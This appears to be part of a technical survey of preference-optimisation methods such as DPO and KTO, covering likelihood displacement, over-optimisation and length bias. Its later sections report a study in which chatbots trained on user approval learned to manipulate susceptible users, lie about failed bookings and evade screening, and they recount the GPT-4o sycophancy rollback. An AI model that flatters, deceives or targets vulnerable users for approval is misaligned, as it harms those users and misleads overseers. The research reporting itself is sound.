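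Other researchers want to change the theory behind the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to an implicit reward that does not fully account for answers outside the data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) seeks replacements for the KL divergence that would stop DPO from driving both probabilities towards zero. Researchers have not agreed on any of these explanations, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue.

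Razin and colleagues point out, though, that DPO has often improved general chat models, which suggests that displacement is usually harmless there. Displacement is most dangerous when a small change in wording reverses what an answer does, such as turning a refusal into compliance.

### Protecting the preferred image

In image generators, the equivalent failure is that the denoising error rises on both the preferred and rejected images while the gap between the two errors widens. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with Diffusion-DPO. With longer training, the pictures developed oversaturated colours and texture faults.

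Their remedy weakens the rejected image's part of an update when it would harm the preferred image. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two errors, and let λ be the weight on the rejected image. After a small step of size η, the preferred image's error changes by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \lambda\, g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

The preferred image's error does not rise as long as λ, the weight on the rejected image, is at most ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l). If g_w · g_l is zero or negative, the rejected image does not raise this error and keeps its full weight. Suppose ‖g_w‖² is 1 and g_w · g_l is 2. At full weight, the preferred image's error rises by η. At a weight of 0.5 it stays the same, and at 0.2 it falls by 0.6η.

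Calculating these gradients for every parameter made training steps 72% slower. The method therefore uses the gradients of the model's output instead, which the software has already computed, and multiplies the limit by a safety factor (0.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.4 for SDXL). This makes the protection approximate. The formula also holds only for small steps.

The table shows scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 prompts.

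| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | −0.05 |
| SFT | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 0.17 |
| DPO-Positive, adapted to images | 0.2144 | 0.2780 | 0.37 |
| Diffusion-SDPO | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 0.62 |

On automatic metrics, Diffusion-SDPO clearly improved on Diffusion-DPO and on the Smaug remedy, but SFT did about as well. On this old model, the safeguard may help mainly by making training more like imitation, since its safety factor removes at least 90% of the rejected image's influence whenever the gradients strongly conflict. SDXL is a better test because SFT lowered its PickScore, from 0.2290 to 0.2228. Diffusion-SDPO raised it to 0.2308, compared with 0.2288 for Diffusion-DPO.

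TPO's cap on the error under an altered caption serves a similar purpose.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, a policy can exploit errors in the reward model, so that the score keeps rising while the policy's answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using one reward model in place of human labellers and training a second, less accurate one on its labels.

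DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, each with seven values of beta, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

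As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. When beta was small, most runs did best after only 25% of the data and then got worse. The smallest model started to deteriorate almost immediately. Win rates fell less with IPO than with the other two methods, and at 6.9 billion parameters they fell little or not at all.

A formula that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF also fitted these results:

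$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

R is the quality of the answers, and a and b depend on the model and the data. If a is 2 and b is 1, quality rises from 2.0 at a distance of 1 to a peak of 2.7 at a distance of 2.7, then returns to about 2.0 at a distance of 5. A quadratic in d fitted almost equally well, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

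For DPO, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly predicted a model's win rate well. Developers therefore have to test the model's answers during training, preferably in several ways, since Oh and colleagues saw win rates rise while benchmark accuracy fell.

The cause lies partly in the DPO loss. Xu and colleagues, comparing DPO with PPO, proved that this loss can lead to a policy that favours answers outside the data. In a small simulation by Rafailov and colleagues with only one preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to such answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) adds that DPO matches RLHF only if the policy can represent the true reward, and that its result is otherwise unreliable.

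Training settings determine how much damage this does. A larger beta or an earlier stop keeps the policy closer to the reference model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that, with beta at 0.01, the performance of existing methods usually peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The paper's own method avoided this decline in those tests by reweighting the existing answers to correct for the policy's drift from the model that wrote them.

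Rafailov and colleagues also use their 2024 results to argue that some likelihood displacement is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before DPO. If it then reproduces their distribution, any change to the policy lowers their average log-probability. For example, suppose the preferred answers are split equally between two explanations of stale bread, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. If the policy moves to 80% and 20%, the average log-ratio is

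$$0.5\ln 1.6 + 0.5\ln 0.4 \approx -0.22$$

The average has fallen even if the 80% explanation is the better one. In the experiments, win rates rose at first as this average fell, and dropped only after it had fallen a long way. This argument explains a moderate fall in the average, but cases such as the lost refusals are still worrying because the probability went to harmful answers.

### Why answers get longer

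Length is the best-studied bias that DPO exaggerates. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets in which people had slightly favoured longer answers. In Anthropic's dialogues, preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

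To find out why, the researchers compared the implicit reward with answer length. The two were almost unrelated on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward on the model's own answers. The bias therefore grew when the model moved beyond its training data, much as a policy in RLHF learns to produce answers that its reward model scores too highly.

Their remedy starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts α for every token in an answer. DPO's derivation then gives

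$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\text{margin} + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens. Suppose the margin is zero, α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 40 tokens longer. The extra term is 0.4, so the pair's weight in training drops from 0.50 to 0.40. If the preferred answer is 40 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.60. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

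At the same beta, the length penalty shortened answers without significantly changing the win rate. It also made smaller values of beta usable. Models trained with a small beta and the penalty wrote answers as short as those from ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

In a longer run on dialogue, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of the data, when its answers were already nearly twice as long as the SFT model's. The version with the length penalty kept improving over two passes through the data and ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO and answers little more than half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns the judge's preference for longer answers and then fails to learn subtler qualities.

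The preference labels introduce a bias towards longer answers, and the DPO loss amplifies it. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes more of this bias to the loss, arguing that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length. Its modified loss shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

A length penalty corrects only for length, however, and developers have to know about a bias before they can penalise it. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that the penalty did not stop over-optimisation and might have made it worse. The 2026 experiments with BPS showed that length is still a problem in newer models.

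### When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly

Yuan and colleagues designed their method, HyPO, to prevent premature satisfaction, in which DPO nearly stops learning from a pair while the policy still favours the rejected answer. HyPO replaces the reference model's margin with zero whenever that margin is negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\Big)$$

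Δ_θ is the preferred answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the policy, and Δ_ref is the same quantity under the reference model. In the earlier example, with beta at 1, Δ_θ is −1 and Δ_ref is −3. DPO uses Δ_θ − Δ_ref = 2, while HyPO uses −1, which raises the pair's weight from 0.12 to 0.73.

The effect depends on beta. At the common setting of 0.1, DPO would give the same pair a weight of 0.45, so training would hardly slow down. The problem would become serious only if the reference model's lead for the rejected answer were about ten times as large, which can happen with long answers.

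On Llama 3 8B, HyPO beat DPO in 55.9% of cases. HyPO's policy gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 60.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 55.9% for DPO. The 41% average improvement in the paper's main results came from a stronger version that also had a better reference model and an extra target margin. Removing those two additions reduced that version's 8.9-point lead over DPO on a chat benchmark by about 4.2 points, so the change to the reference margin accounts for roughly half of the gain.

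The loss causes premature satisfaction, though the choice of reference model affects how often it occurs. Some researchers would drop the reference model, as SimPO does, while others would use a better one. Yuan and colleagues reply that dropping it makes training less stable, and that even a strong reference model ranks many pairs wrongly. They accept that HyPO may do more harm than DPO when a label is wrong and the reference model ranks the pair correctly.

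One can also argue for leaving DPO as it is, because its objective is designed to keep some of the reference model's tendencies. Whether this is a fault depends on how much the developer trusts the labels.

### Training on users' approval

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks suit KTO well as labels, but users may approve of an answer because it flatters them or because they cannot see that it is false.

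Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model trains repeatedly on such feedback. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the conversations. KTO then trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated ones, and the new version talked to users in the next round. The conversations started from about 128,000 different openings in four kinds of situation:

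| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

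The original model had gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In those tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made only some users susceptible in the therapy-style conversations. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the notes did not mention gullibility, so the model could use other clues to tell the users apart.

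### Which safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-style talk, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which could lead a developer to think the problem had gone away.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of written principles, a five-point scale of harm and a version that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case. In the booking task, screening stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

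Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference in scores disappeared. An AI judge could recognise the open encouragement in therapy-style conversations, but only when it was given conversations like those in training, which outsiders would not have. It often missed the subtler behaviour in the booking and advice tasks.

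Williams and colleagues blame the feedback, not KTO. In early experiments, another method, which trains the model to imitate the highest-rated conversations, gave similar results. Repeated rounds of training also contribute, because each round reinforces whatever the latest version of the model did that got approval.

The study's main weakness is that it involved no real people. The researchers acknowledge that the advice task was unrealistic and that many real users would not reward such behaviour. They reply that the 2% result depends on only a small minority doing so. They also expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit individually, since a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

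### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

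OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why an update made a model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

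OpenAI's account describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals and does not mention KTO. The case supports Williams and colleagues' concern about user feedback as a source of labels, but it is not evidence about KTO's loss. Sycophancy can also arise without user feedback, since Blank and colleagues traced it to pairs that no user had rated.

The checks before release missed the problem for reasons similar to those in the simulated study. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data.

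OpenAI treats the failure as avoidable and still describes thumbs-down clicks as a useful sign that something went wrong. In a separate statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the user data looked good.
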